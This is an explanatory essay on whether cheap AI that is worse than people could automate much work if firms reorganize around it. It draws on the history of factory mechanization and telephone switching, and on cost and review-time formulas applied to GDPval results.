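# Can cheap AI that is worse than people automate work by reorganizing it?

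## What exactly is claimed, and what would AI not need?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For most of its history it concerned physical work, such as handling crops, cloth or car parts. AI systems that write text and code and operate office software have brought it to desk work. Much of the debate about these systems is over when AI will match people at every kind of mental work. Researchers call a system that could do that artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

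According to one line of argument, that date matters much less than people assume. AI is cheap and fast, and a firm that has one copy can run ten thousand. So if firms reorganize work to suit it, AI might replace a great deal of human labor even if it stays worse than people at much of what they do and copes badly with anything unfamiliar. Economists, AI forecasters and safety researchers have each contributed parts of this argument, and they do not all mean the same thing by "task" or "automate".

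### The terms

A task is a unit of work that yields an output, such as a reconciled account or a translated contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Machines take over tasks, but that alone doesn't determine what happens to the job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two clerical jobs of forty years ago. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, while inventory clerks examined stock and kept the records. Both jobs involved a lot of what economists call "routine" work, which follows explicit rules, and both seemed likely to disappear once offices had computers. Yet the two jobs changed in different ways, so counting the tasks a computer could do would have been a poor way to predict what happened to each.

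Tasks break down into steps, the smallest pieces of a workflow that a firm can hand to a person or a machine. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe a data scientist with five of them: define the business question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft a report, present the findings. Suppose the data scientist asks an AI tool for the report, and the tool fetches the data and runs the analysis along the way without anyone looking. That is automation of the fetching and the analysis, because the machine does them unattended. The drafting is a case of augmentation: a person does the step with the machine's help, here by requesting the draft and checking it. The other two steps stay manual. Five steps have become three things for the worker to do, which is a small example of workflow redesign, that is, changing the steps, their order or who does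 them to suit the machine. (Usage varies. Demirer and colleagues reserve "task" for blocks of steps like these, while older economic models use it for the single step.)

AI is subhuman at a task when its output is, on average, worse than a competent worker's. A system that does better than the worker on nine items out of ten but fails absurdly on the tenth may still be subhuman, if those failures do enough damage.

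Whether an AI is subhuman can usually be answered for a particular task, but not for the system as a whole. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four computer checks of the proof finished without errors. Yet models still do worse than people at much paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI's freelance project at least equal to a paid professional's, and the highest score in the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page is 41.3%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard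 for an employee.

Generalization means doing well on new kinds of task with little or no training on them. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This defines it by its effects, but *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* uses the term only for systems that can outperform people in "all forms of cognitive and physical labor". By that definition, AI that is worse than people could never be transformative, however much it changed the economy.

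### The argument, laid out

1. Low cost, speed and numbers can make up for lower quality.
2. Firms can rearrange work so that it no longer calls for the skills AI lacks.
3. Firms will do this.
4. They can do it to most work.
5. So large economic effects may come before AI matches people.

The claim that low cost and large numbers make up for quality covers two different ideas. One is that a firm accepts worse output because it costs so much less. The other is that using many copies improves the output itself. Lukas Finnveden, writing while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for the second idea. Training a model takes so much more computation than running it that whoever can train one can also run an enormous number of copies. So when AI first does more AI research than people do, each copy can be a rather poor researcher per second of thinking. Together, the copies make up for this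 by thinking for much longer than a skilled person would need to, splitting problems into small pieces and passing them around, or generating many candidate solutions and picking one. Finnveden acknowledged that this argument assumes numbers and speed can substitute for intelligence. If they cannot, people would go on dominating AI research until the machines finally "get it", and would then fall behind by a huge margin.

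Picking the best of a thousand attempts also requires a way to recognize it. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a thousand bad attempts take little more than computing time. A person has to review an architectural drawing for a client, and few people would want to review a thousand. This may be part of why AI has gone so much further in mathematics than in freelance work.

If a thousand mediocre attempts plus a good filter produce work as good as a professional's, the AI also no longer counts as worse than people at that task, even though each attempt is. Finnveden later acknowledged that "many mediocre or specialized AIs" might be a bad summary of systems that turn extra computation into better answers.

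Whether firms can reorganize work so that it no longer needs the skills AI lacks is a separate question from how good the AI is. Car makers laid out the line so that a simple arm, always in the same place, could make the same weld, rather than waiting for a robot that could work at a human workstation. For office work, Demirer and colleagues derive a less obvious possibility, that a firm may give AI some steps people do better in order to reduce checking.

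The premise that firms will actually do this tends to get the least attention, and the timing depends on it. Demirer and colleagues separate a short run, in which a firm takes its jobs and wages as given and chooses only where to use AI, from a long run, in which it also redraws the jobs. They expect reorganization to have the larger effects, but later. If firms take fifteen years to reorganize and AI matches people in five, the large effects will come too late, and line 5 is false even if every other line is true. Firms also may not know how to reorganize. Demirer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kim and colleagues kept AI tools and training the same across a group of startups and varied only what founders learned about reorganizing production around AI. The results fit an older pattern from information technology, in which the gains come mainly to firms that also change their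 organization.

The weak version of the conclusion is that cheap, subhuman AI can replace people in some jobs. For this, the first three premises need to hold only somewhere, and one employer with a large pile of similar documents and some tolerance for mistakes is enough. The strong version covers most of the economy and needs premise 4, that firms can rearrange most work in this way. An example of a firm that did so, however striking, supports the weak version but is very little evidence for the strong one.

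Suppose every product needs all of its steps, AI does a share *s* of the human work at no cost, and the people it frees move to the remaining steps and work at the old pace. Output per worker then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half the work at most doubles output, however cheap the AI becomes, and a tenfold rise requires automating nine-tenths. The remaining steps are bottlenecks that stay slow or costly and so limit total output. The assumption that nothing can substitute for a slow step is harsh, and relaxing it softens the result, but the strong conclusion still depends on how much of the work reorganization lets AI do.

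*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes a related argument that AI will have large effects before it matches people. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before a real one, and the worse one will already transform the world. This is a good reason to doubt that AI's effects will arrive all at once. It doesn't establish line 5, because a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent machine could still be far better than people at nearly everything. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* compares a "turbocharged economy", where increasingly capable systems drive growth across many sectors, with a path on which AI has only modest effects while it is subhuman, until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement.

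### Doing without generalization

According to the argument, AI could automate work without matching the quality of human work on the task at hand or people's ability to take on new tasks.

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two approaches to building AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimize a system specifically for each task it will perform. In the generalization-based approach, a system uses its experience of other things to pick up new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers had to design a particular way to apply to each use. Ordinary software is similar, since a computer can process almost anything but someone has to write the instructions each time. The game-playing systems of the day were also task-based, becoming good at StarCraft or Go through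 vast experience of that game. Ngo's example of the generalization-based approach was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word but that did well on many other language tasks. People are the extreme case of generalization, since they can learn accountancy even though almost nothing in human evolution or childhood is practice for it.

Ngo treated these as ends of a spectrum, partly because the way people divide up tasks is somewhat arbitrary. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, trained by playing against itself and then faced opponents who played in other styles. We could call this the same task or generalization to a closely related one, and the choice matters little. Most commercial AI in 2026 sits somewhere in the middle. The underlying model generalizes widely, but a firm that uses it for insurance claims still writes the instructions, connects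 the databases and assembles the test cases for that use.

The task-based approach requires this kind of preparation, and the firm pays for it once per task. If getting a system ready for one sort of claim costs $50,000 and saves $5 a claim, it pays off after 10,000 claims. The preparation is therefore worth paying for when work repeats in large volumes, but not when it comes up twice a year. Ngo similarly expected the task-based approach to extend to areas where developers could gather plenty of data, including self-driving cars and perhaps most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, but doubted that it could cover jobs like a chief executive's.

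K. Eric Drexler was more optimistic. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI in terms of services, systems that each perform a bounded job such as translating a text. Simpler services combine into complex ones, and some services only choose and coordinate others. Companies already work this way. No one person knows all of organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but a chemical firm can operate because specialists learn in parallel and someone coordinates their work. Drexler also cites a translation system in which thousands of small, initially identical networks came to specialize in different aspects of language during training, without being assigned them.

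To explain how specialists could add up to generality, Drexler compares the range of tasks to a tiled floor, where similar tasks lie near each other and each service is a tile covering some of them. A request goes to the nearest suitable tile. If it lands in a gap, another service builds a new one to handle it, which takes time and resources the first time. The whole of AI research and development, also automated, supports this process. Drexler argues that a set of services that can keep extending itself in this way already is general artificial intelligence, even though it contains no single all-purpose agent.

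Drexler's picture helps the argument less than it first seems to. It still requires generalization in the service that builds other services, and until AI can do that job well, people have to build each service separately, at a cost for each. Ngo was skeptical that the task-based approach would scale as far as Drexler thought. Drexler's services are also good at what they do, often better than people, so his picture shows how AI might manage without generality but not how it might manage with lower quality.

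### One task at a time

The main rival argument is that AI may take over one task at a time as it becomes better than people at each, so the uses in which it is worse will never matter much. Finnveden raised this as a caveat to the case for large numbers of mediocre machines. AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. If a system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, employers can use it only for the tasks it does well, leave the rest to people, and give it more tasks as the models improve.

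This hypothesis is fully compatible with narrow systems, and Finnveden linked it to Ngo's framework. It allows for large economic effects before AGI, provided AI first matches people on enough tasks. It rules out AI doing much of the work on tasks where it is worse than people.

Driverless cars best illustrate how the value of AI jumps once errors are rare enough that nobody has to watch. Infante points out in *When will AI transform the economy* that about 15 years passed between the first demonstration drives and the point when Waymo's error rate was low enough to remove the human safety monitor. A car that drives itself almost all the time but still has a paid person on board saves very little labor. Without that person, the company can run a fleet around the clock.

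A reader of Infante's essay replied that people were still watching the cars remotely, and that at Cruise, another robotaxi company, each remote worker was monitoring 15 to 20 cars as of 2023. The companies did redesign the work, by moving the human from the car to a screen and having one person watch many cars. But they could do that only once the driving was already very good, which fits the rival hypothesis better than it fits the argument.

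Driving may be an unusually hard case, since an error can kill someone within a second and checking a turn after the car has made it is too late. Plenty of office work is more forgiving. In practice, which view holds depends on review time, the time a person needs to check a machine's output and decide whether to accept it. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, subhuman AI saves nothing until its errors are rare enough to skip the check, and the rival hypothesis holds. If a firm can check quickly, or only once at the end of a long run of steps, using AI can still be cheaper even though its output is worse. The two views therefore predict different things about firms that already use AI. If AI advances one task at a time, these firms should be using it for the steps it performs at least as well as their staff, and for very few others.

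## How did earlier machines take over work without human skill?

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would one day manage companies, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described two ways to make a mechanism work in complicated, changing surroundings. Engineers can make the mechanism flexible enough to cope, or they can simplify the surroundings until an inflexible mechanism will do. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), by the economist Richard Langlois, illustrates the choice with the crossing of North America. The early western explorers walked and climbed, because human legs can handle almost any ground. Once enough people wanted to go west, railroad companies laid track. A steam locomotive can't cross a ditch, but once someone has leveled the ground, it moves far more, far faster, than people on foot.

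People know how to do many things that they can't put into words, which economists call Polanyi's paradox. Programmers can't write a skill into conventional software if they can't state its rules. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) describes two ways around this. One is machine learning, in which a computer infers the rules from examples. The other is environmental control, which means simplifying and standardizing the surroundings so that an inflexible machine can work in them. For example, robots in car factories install windshields on identical new cars, but repair companies send a person to replace a broken windshield because removing the old glass and preparing the frame takes more improvisation than a robot could manage. Cars also depend on environmental control, since they need smooth pavement. Roads, parking lots and similar surfaces cover about 43,000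 square miles of the lower 48 states, roughly the area of Ohio.

Autor's most detailed example is the warehouse system that Amazon acquired when it bought Kiva Systems in 2012. Online retailers employed pickers who ran among the shelves, found each item and packed it. No robot of the time could recognize and grasp thousands of different objects at a reasonable cost, but robots could easily drive across a flat floor. Kiva's engineers therefore had robots do the driving and left the grasping to people.

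1. Robots, which are essentially motorized carts, carry empty racks of shelves to a loading area, where people put merchandise in the exact places that the software indicates.
2. The robots take the racks into storage, and the software decides where each should stand given expected demand.
3. When an order arrives, robots bring the right racks to a packing area. A laser pointer shows a person which item to take, and the person packs and labels it.

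People in Amazon's warehouses still handled every object, but they no longer had to walk to it. This saved a great deal of labor without requiring robots that could handle the objects, though the warehouses have changed since. Google's self-driving car also relied on advance preparation, and in 2014 Autor compared it to a train running on invisible tracks. Engineers had prepared detailed maps of the roads, signals and signs, and the car compared its sensor readings with them. If a police officer stood where the map showed a traffic light, the car signaled for its human operator to take over.

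### Dividing work and merging it again

People reorganized mental work in this way long before computers. In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of logarithm tables, and he got the idea of dividing up the calculation from Adam Smith's account of the division of labor in *The Wealth of Nations*. According to Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed calculating engines, a few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, a second small group turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty people filled in the tables by adding and subtracting. Most of this last group knew little more arithmetic than that, and Babbage reported that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

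Babbage argued that an employer who divides up a job can buy exactly the skill each part requires. Someone who earns eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend part of that day turning a wheel, because another person will do it for sixpence. For the same reason, an accomplished mathematician should not do sums. Babbage also saw that once a step needed only simple arithmetic, a machine might do it, although he never finished the engines he designed to do so. Mathematicians would still have chosen the formulas if the engines had been built.

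Langlois argues that automation usually reorganizes work rather than putting a machine in each worker's seat, and uses matches as an example. Families in and around Jönköping, in Sweden, once made matches at home, with each household doing one part of the work, such as cutting the wood, gluing the boxes or coating the tips with chemicals. In 1844 two brothers, Johan and Carl Lundström, opened a factory there, and in 1870 they hired the inventor Alexander Lagerman to mechanize it further. Lagerman's machines combined many of the separate steps, often in a very different order from the one people had followed, and the workers' new job was to look after the machines.

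Merging steps like this could save a huge amount of labor. Smith described ten men who divided up the work of making pins and produced about 48,000 a day, or almost 5,000 each. By Karl Marx's time, a machine made 145,000 a day and one woman or girl minded four machines, so each worker produced almost 600,000. By 1980, one person could supervise 24 machines that together made about 6 million pins a day.

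### A survey of hand and machine work

Pins may be an extreme case, but a US government survey covers a broader range of goods. In 1894 Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to measure how machinery affected labor, partly because the people who remembered the old methods were dying out. For each of 626 narrowly specified manufactured goods, Wright's agents compared a producer that worked by hand with a factory that used machines. They listed every step in order, recorded the labor time, the tools and any steam or water power, and matched the hand steps to the factory steps. The report, *Hand and Machine Labor*, appeared in 1899. It was so intricate that Wright thought nobody could compute even a summary of it, and economists made little use of it for a century.

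Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, digitized the survey. Their main example is 100 pairs of men's laced shoes, which took 72 steps by hand and 173 in the factory. The hand shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved wooden lasts, the forms that shoes are built around. The carving took 54 minutes a pair, or about 90 hours for the batch. The factory bought ready-made lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs. Manufacturers had no machine that could measure a foot, but they could stop measuring feet because customers bought the nearest size.

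Other parts of shoemaking became more complicated. A hand shoemaker could cut the uppers of a pair from one hide, so choosing the leather took one step. In the factory it took eight, because workers had to sort pieces from different hides and match them by look and feel. Steam drove 80 of the factory's 173 steps, including trimming and polishing. Workers still cut out the parts with scissors and knives.

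Across all the goods, the factories needed only about a seventh of the labor time. To test how much of this gain came from steam, *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) compared powered and unpowered steps in the production of the same good. Power cut the labor time of a step by a further 65 percent, but it accounts for only about a third of the overall gain. Factories had powered only about 55 percent of the steps that also existed in hand production, and the unpowered steps had sped up a great deal too. Even a third is probably too high, because managers would have mechanized the steps where they expected to save the most. To correct for this, an expert in the history of technology judged which steps a machine could have done by 1900, based on the verbs that described the work, such as "cutting" or "overseeing". This correction lowered the estimate to about a quarter.

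Finer division of labor accounts for another 16 percent or so, though this is a correlation and may not be causal. A worker did two steps in the typical hand shop and only one in the typical factory. *Deskilling*, by Atack, Margo and Rhode, finds that powered machinery explains just 7 to 15 percent of the loss of skill that came with the factory. Most of the loss must have come from other changes, presumably including the division of labor.

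The survey also shows that redesign was often less radical at the level of individual steps. About two-thirds of the hand steps had a single factory counterpart with the same content, whether or not a machine now did it. Skiving, or thinning the leather where pieces overlap, still meant running a knife along an edge, but the knife was now part of a powered machine. Where the factory had merged several hand steps into one, labor time fell to about 6.5 percent of its old level, compared with 19 percent for steps that carried over one for one. But the more thoroughly rearranged steps lose most of their advantage when Atack and colleagues compare steps in making the same good. So inventors often copied individual steps, but they and the factory owners rarely copied the craftsman's whole way of working.

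### Why redesign took so long

Wright's agents compared two finished ways of working and couldn't show how painful it was to move from one to the other. Electricity is the standard example of a slow transition. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain to fellow economists why computers might take a long time to raise productivity. In the History News Network's retelling, generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, yet in 1900 an observer would have seen little evidence that electricity made business more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and shafts, so builders stacked the floors around it. At first, many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the old shafts, which left the building and the flow of work unchanged.

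The larger gains came when factories put a motor on each machine and could arrange the machines to suit the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this change to between 1880 and 1930. It saved energy, but Devine considers the increase in output per unit of capital and labor more important. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War. Electrification mostly replaced shafts rather than people, so it is better evidence of how long productivity gains can take to arrive than of how machines do without human skill. There is no reason to expect every such transition to take forty years. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, stresses that these transitions are contingent and depend on their own history.

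Telephone switching is a closer parallel to AI because a machine took over the main task of a large occupation. Early callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigate why the change took almost ninety years.

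AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching partly because the early machines weren't good enough. When it tested automatic switches in the early 1900s, they neither saved much money nor improved the service. It took another decade of tests, until around 1917, for the switches to match operators on speed and errors, and AT&T then began recommending them for large cities. This counts somewhat against the argument that firms will reorganize around machines that do worse work than people. AT&T's behavior fits the rival view better, that firms wait until a machine matches people at the step it would take over.

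Telephone operators did much more than plug in wires. They listened to the request, timed the call, wrote the billing ticket and helped when something went wrong. Strowger's switch responded only to electrical pulses, so callers had to produce them by turning a dial. AT&T had to supply new telephones, numbers and directories, and sometimes new buildings. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so engineers assigned letters to the digits on the dial and callers dialed the first letters of the name. AT&T used newspapers, radio, movie previews and demonstrations to teach people to dial, and some customers resented having to do it themselves.

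Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to explain why such a company might not automate even one task. Suppose that every activity in the company involves a task of its own plus one shared task, here the switching. Mechanizing either one lowers the cost of the activity by α/2, and there is a further saving of β if the company does both in the same way, whether by hand or by machine. The cost per activity is then:

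- 1 − β if people do everything
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the switching
- 1 − α − β if machines do everything

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, these come to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.50. Automating the switching alone makes the company worse off, even though the machine is cheaper at switching. Automating everything makes it much better off, but it then has to pay for all the changes together.

City size explains much of the remaining delay. *Q* subscribers have *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. This made manual service disproportionately complex in big cities, where automatic switching saved the most. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least partly automated, compared with 7 percent of those below the top 500. AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly may have influenced the pace, but automation was also slow under state-owned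 telephone services, taking from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia.

For *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when towns changed to dial telephones, then compared census records from before and after. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while AT&T's engineers had expected a reduction of 70 to 80 percent. The remaining operators tended to be older and handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. Telephone companies hired more clerks and mechanics, but their total employment still fell by about 30 percent. Later generations of young women were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

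### Why machines stayed narrow

The redesigned telephone system still needed operators for calls that didn't fit it. Langlois describes people in such jobs as buffers between unpredictable surroundings and a process that needs predictable inputs. A professor who grades essays is a buffer for the registrar's office, which can process a letter grade but not an essay. A faster production line loses more output when something unexpected happens, so an assembly line needs mechanics, inspectors and engineers around it. Wright's survey has figures for this kind of work. A third of all factory steps had no counterpart in the hand shop, and about a fifth of these new steps consisted of supervising workers or inspecting products. Engineers and firemen who ran the steam engines did another 15 percent.

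Langlois argues that firms would want narrow machines even if engineers knew how to build general ones. Simon was very optimistic about AI, and predicted in 1960 that within 25 years machines would be technically able to do every job in an organization. But he did not conclude that they would do every job. He thought the division of work would depend on comparative advantage, that is, on which tasks people and machines were each relatively better at. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, Simon expected firms to employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

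Langlois adds that it is almost always cheaper to simplify a machine's surroundings than to build one that can adapt to them, and that fast production also needs predictable inputs. The computer maker Dell let customers choose the processor, memory and drives, and could still produce at high volume because every choice came from a fixed menu. A neighborhood computer shop could handle more unusual requests, but far fewer orders.

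This reasoning from 2002 assumes that someone has to design and pay for each kind of flexibility. With today's language models, a developer pays for the general ability once, in training, and can then sell it to thousands of firms. For a firm with a narrow task, using a general model may well be cheaper than building a specialized one. Langlois partly anticipated this when he noted that software can turn one computer into almost any kind of specialized machine. His point about uniform inputs holds up better. They make even a flexible machine cheaper to run and easier to check, so firms that give work to one still have a reason to make that work more uniform.

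### Were these cases selected for success?

Wright's agents looked for the "most modern" factories, and the goods they studied were not a random sample of manufacturing. They found a hand producer from the same period for only about a quarter of the goods. For the rest they used older records, so the hand methods were on average about 27 years older than the machine methods. Atack and colleagues calculate an almost sixfold gain in productivity for the steps they could match. Their rough estimate for manufacturing as a whole is 1.5 percent growth a year, which compounds to a little over fourfold in a century. The factories in the survey were therefore better than average, but not extremely so.

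Match factories and telephone exchanges are famous because they worked, and nobody seems to have surveyed the redesigns that firms tried and gave up. The same sources do mention a few failures. AT&T's early trials failed, and the company succeeded only after years of further development. Langlois says the automat, a restaurant where customers collected their food from vending machines, "failed miserably" in the 1950s as a replacement for waiters. Cash machines, in contrast, took over much of what bank tellers did. Langlois argues that the outcome depends on how cheaply a firm can take the variation out of a service. That is plausible but hard to test, because it is much easier to say which services were simple to standardize once we know which ones survived.

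Many useful machines also required little redesign of the work around them. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of washing machines, which replaced hand laundering with few other changes because the task hardly interacted with any others. Listing only dramatic reorganizations makes reorganization look more necessary than it was.

The most serious limitation for the argument about AI is that most of these machines, though they lacked general skill, were at least as good as people at the step they performed. Wright's agents knew that many people considered factory goods inferior, and went to great lengths to find ones that were not. In the data that Atack and colleagues analyze, 63 percent of the steps were for goods the agents thought were better made by machine, and only 6 percent were for goods they preferred handmade. So the survey provides very little evidence of how often a worse product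 won because it was cheap. The factory shoe may be an example. It no longer followed the shape of one customer's foot, but the survey treated it as the same product as the handmade shoe and didn't mention size in describing it.

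## When is a cheaper but worse worker the better choice?

Unlike most of the factory owners in Wright's survey, a firm considering AI that is worse than people has to accept lower quality to get a lower price. Economists have a simple rule for choosing between a person and a machine, but it leaves out most of what makes this choice hard.

### The cost rule

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo developed much of the task model, which economists use to study automation. In this model, an economy's output comes from many tasks, and firms choose which kind of worker or machine does each one. According to *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a task goes to whichever kind of worker or machine produces a unit of it at the lowest cost. The unit cost of labor is the hourly wage divided by output per hour, and the same calculation works for a machine.

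Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes ten forms in that time, while a program costs $1 an hour and processes two. The clerk costs $3 a form and the program costs 50 cents, so the firm should use the program even though it is five times slower.

The choice depends on wages as well as the technology. If other employers compete for clerks, wages rise and firms hand more forms to the program, even though the program hasn't improved. If wages fall, some of the work goes back to people.

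In this model, a worse machine is just one that produces fewer units. Its output and a person's add together, so a firm can make up any shortfall with more hours or more copies of the machine. That makes sense for processing forms but not for writing legal briefs, because several careless briefs can't replace a good one.

The rule also doesn't measure how much anyone gains from the switch. Acemoglu and Restrepo introduced the term "so-so" technology in 2019 for automation that displaces workers but saves very little. Acemoglu's examples include self-checkout and automated phone menus, according to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. At a self-checkout, the customer does much of the cashier's former work.

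In the simplest version of the model, the gain in productivity is found by multiplying the affected workers' share of national income, the share of their tasks that machines take over, and the percentage saved on those tasks. Suppose a group earns a fifth of national income and loses a tenth of its tasks. Productivity rises by about 0.1 percent if machines do those tasks for 5 percent less, and by 1 percent or slightly more if they do them at half the cost, though the workers lose the same tasks in both cases.

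Subhuman AI that is only just good enough to undercut people saves little money, so it could displace many workers without coming close to transforming the economy. The effect on workers can be large. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016 and found that losing 10 percent of its tasks to automation lowered a group's relative wages by about 12 percent.

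### Adding the cost of review

Quality matters once someone has to check the work. Say a person takes *H* minutes to do a task. A model takes *M* minutes to produce a draft, a person takes *R* minutes to review it, and the draft is acceptable with probability *w*. If it isn't, the person discards it and does the task from scratch. The expected time is:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

A more persistent person would ask for another draft whenever one fails, and never do the task by hand. This takes 1/*w* attempts on average, so the expected time is:

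(*M* + *R*)/*w*

Both of these are less than *H* under exactly the same condition:

*w* > (*M* + *R*)/*H*

Each attempt takes *M* + *R* minutes and has a chance *w* of saving *H* minutes, so it is worth making if *wH* is greater than *M* + *R*. After a failed draft, the person faces the same choice again, so if the first attempt was worth making, the next one is too.

Even a very bad model can be worth using. If drafting and reviewing together take a tenth as long as doing the work, a model that fails 85 percent of the time still saves time on average. But a model that fails only 15 percent of the time takes more time than it saves if drafting and reviewing take nine-tenths as long as the work.

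*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, collected the data needed to apply these formulas to professional work. It covers the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. In one task, shown on the *GDPval* poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated procedure for handling reservations.

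For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and graders agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok's work occasionally included its own name.

On these tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and reviewers took 109 to check it. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, so its break-even point was (4.5 + 109)/404, or 28 percent, with review accounting for 27 of those points. Experts preferred GPT-5's draft 39 percent of the time, which is well short of parity but enough to save some time.

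OpenAI has since reported far higher scores, with GPT-5.5 winning or tying 84.9 percent of comparisons (*Introducing GPT-5.5*). The first four rows below are from Patwardhan and colleagues, and the others come from putting different values of *w* into the same formulas. The last row assumes instant drafts, and the two above it keep GPT-5's drafting time of 4.5 minutes.

| | Chance that a draft passes | Speed-up with one try, then redo | Speed-up when trying until a draft passes |
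|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| Parity with experts | 50% | 1.28× | 1.78× |
| GPT-5.5 (counting ties) | 84.9% | 2.3× | 3.0× |
| Perfect and instant | 100% | 3.7× | 3.7× |

A worse worker can be the better choice, but the gain is small. If the reviewer rejects everything that falls short of the expert's own work, no AI below parity can double output in this workflow. Even a perfect, instant model would speed up the work only 3.7 times, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reading each draft. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5's speed-up with repeated tries from 1.39 to about 2.7 times, without any improvement in the model.

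OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that frontier models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. Those figures compare the expert's time with the model's time and, as OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement, leave out human oversight, iteration and integration. Once Patwardhan and colleagues include the cost of reviewing and redoing the work, GPT-5's advantage falls from 474 times cheaper to between 1.18 and 1.63 times cheaper.

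Some of the assumptions underestimate the AI. The formulas leave out the time firms spend reviewing people's work. If that review also took 109 minutes, break-even would fall to 22 percent and the ceiling would rise to 4.7 times. People could also often repair a failed draft instead of starting again, and get better at writing prompts with practice.

Other assumptions are too generous to the AI. The GDPval tasks came with all the relevant context, which somebody has to write down. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing a specification for a medium-sized software feature takes 45 to 90 minutes. An extra hour of preparation per GDPval task would raise the success rate GPT-5 needs to break even from 28 to 43 percent, above the 39 percent it achieved.

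The figures for repeated tries also assume that every task is equally hard for the model. If GPT-5 instead passed 78 percent of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, its average would still be 39 percent, but a person who kept retrying it on the other half would never finish. A person who knew which half was which could use the model only where it works, and would get a speed-up of about 1.47 times. Much of the value of a subhuman worker therefore depends on knowing where it fails.

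### How good does the work need to be?

The formulas use the chance that a draft is acceptable, but the GDPval score is the chance that it beats the work of an expert with many years of experience. Many employers would accept less. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 percent were rated bad or catastrophic, and in 23 percent of cases the new experts thought GPT-5's draft was better.

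GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of comparisons, and roughly 18 percent of all its drafts were unfit for use. A firm that accepted any usable draft would keep the other 82 percent, for a speed-up of 2.2 times with one try or 2.9 times with repeated tries. That is about double the speed-up for a firm that insists on expert quality, with the same model and reviewers. This is probably the strongest support for the claim that firms can accept worse work because it is cheap.

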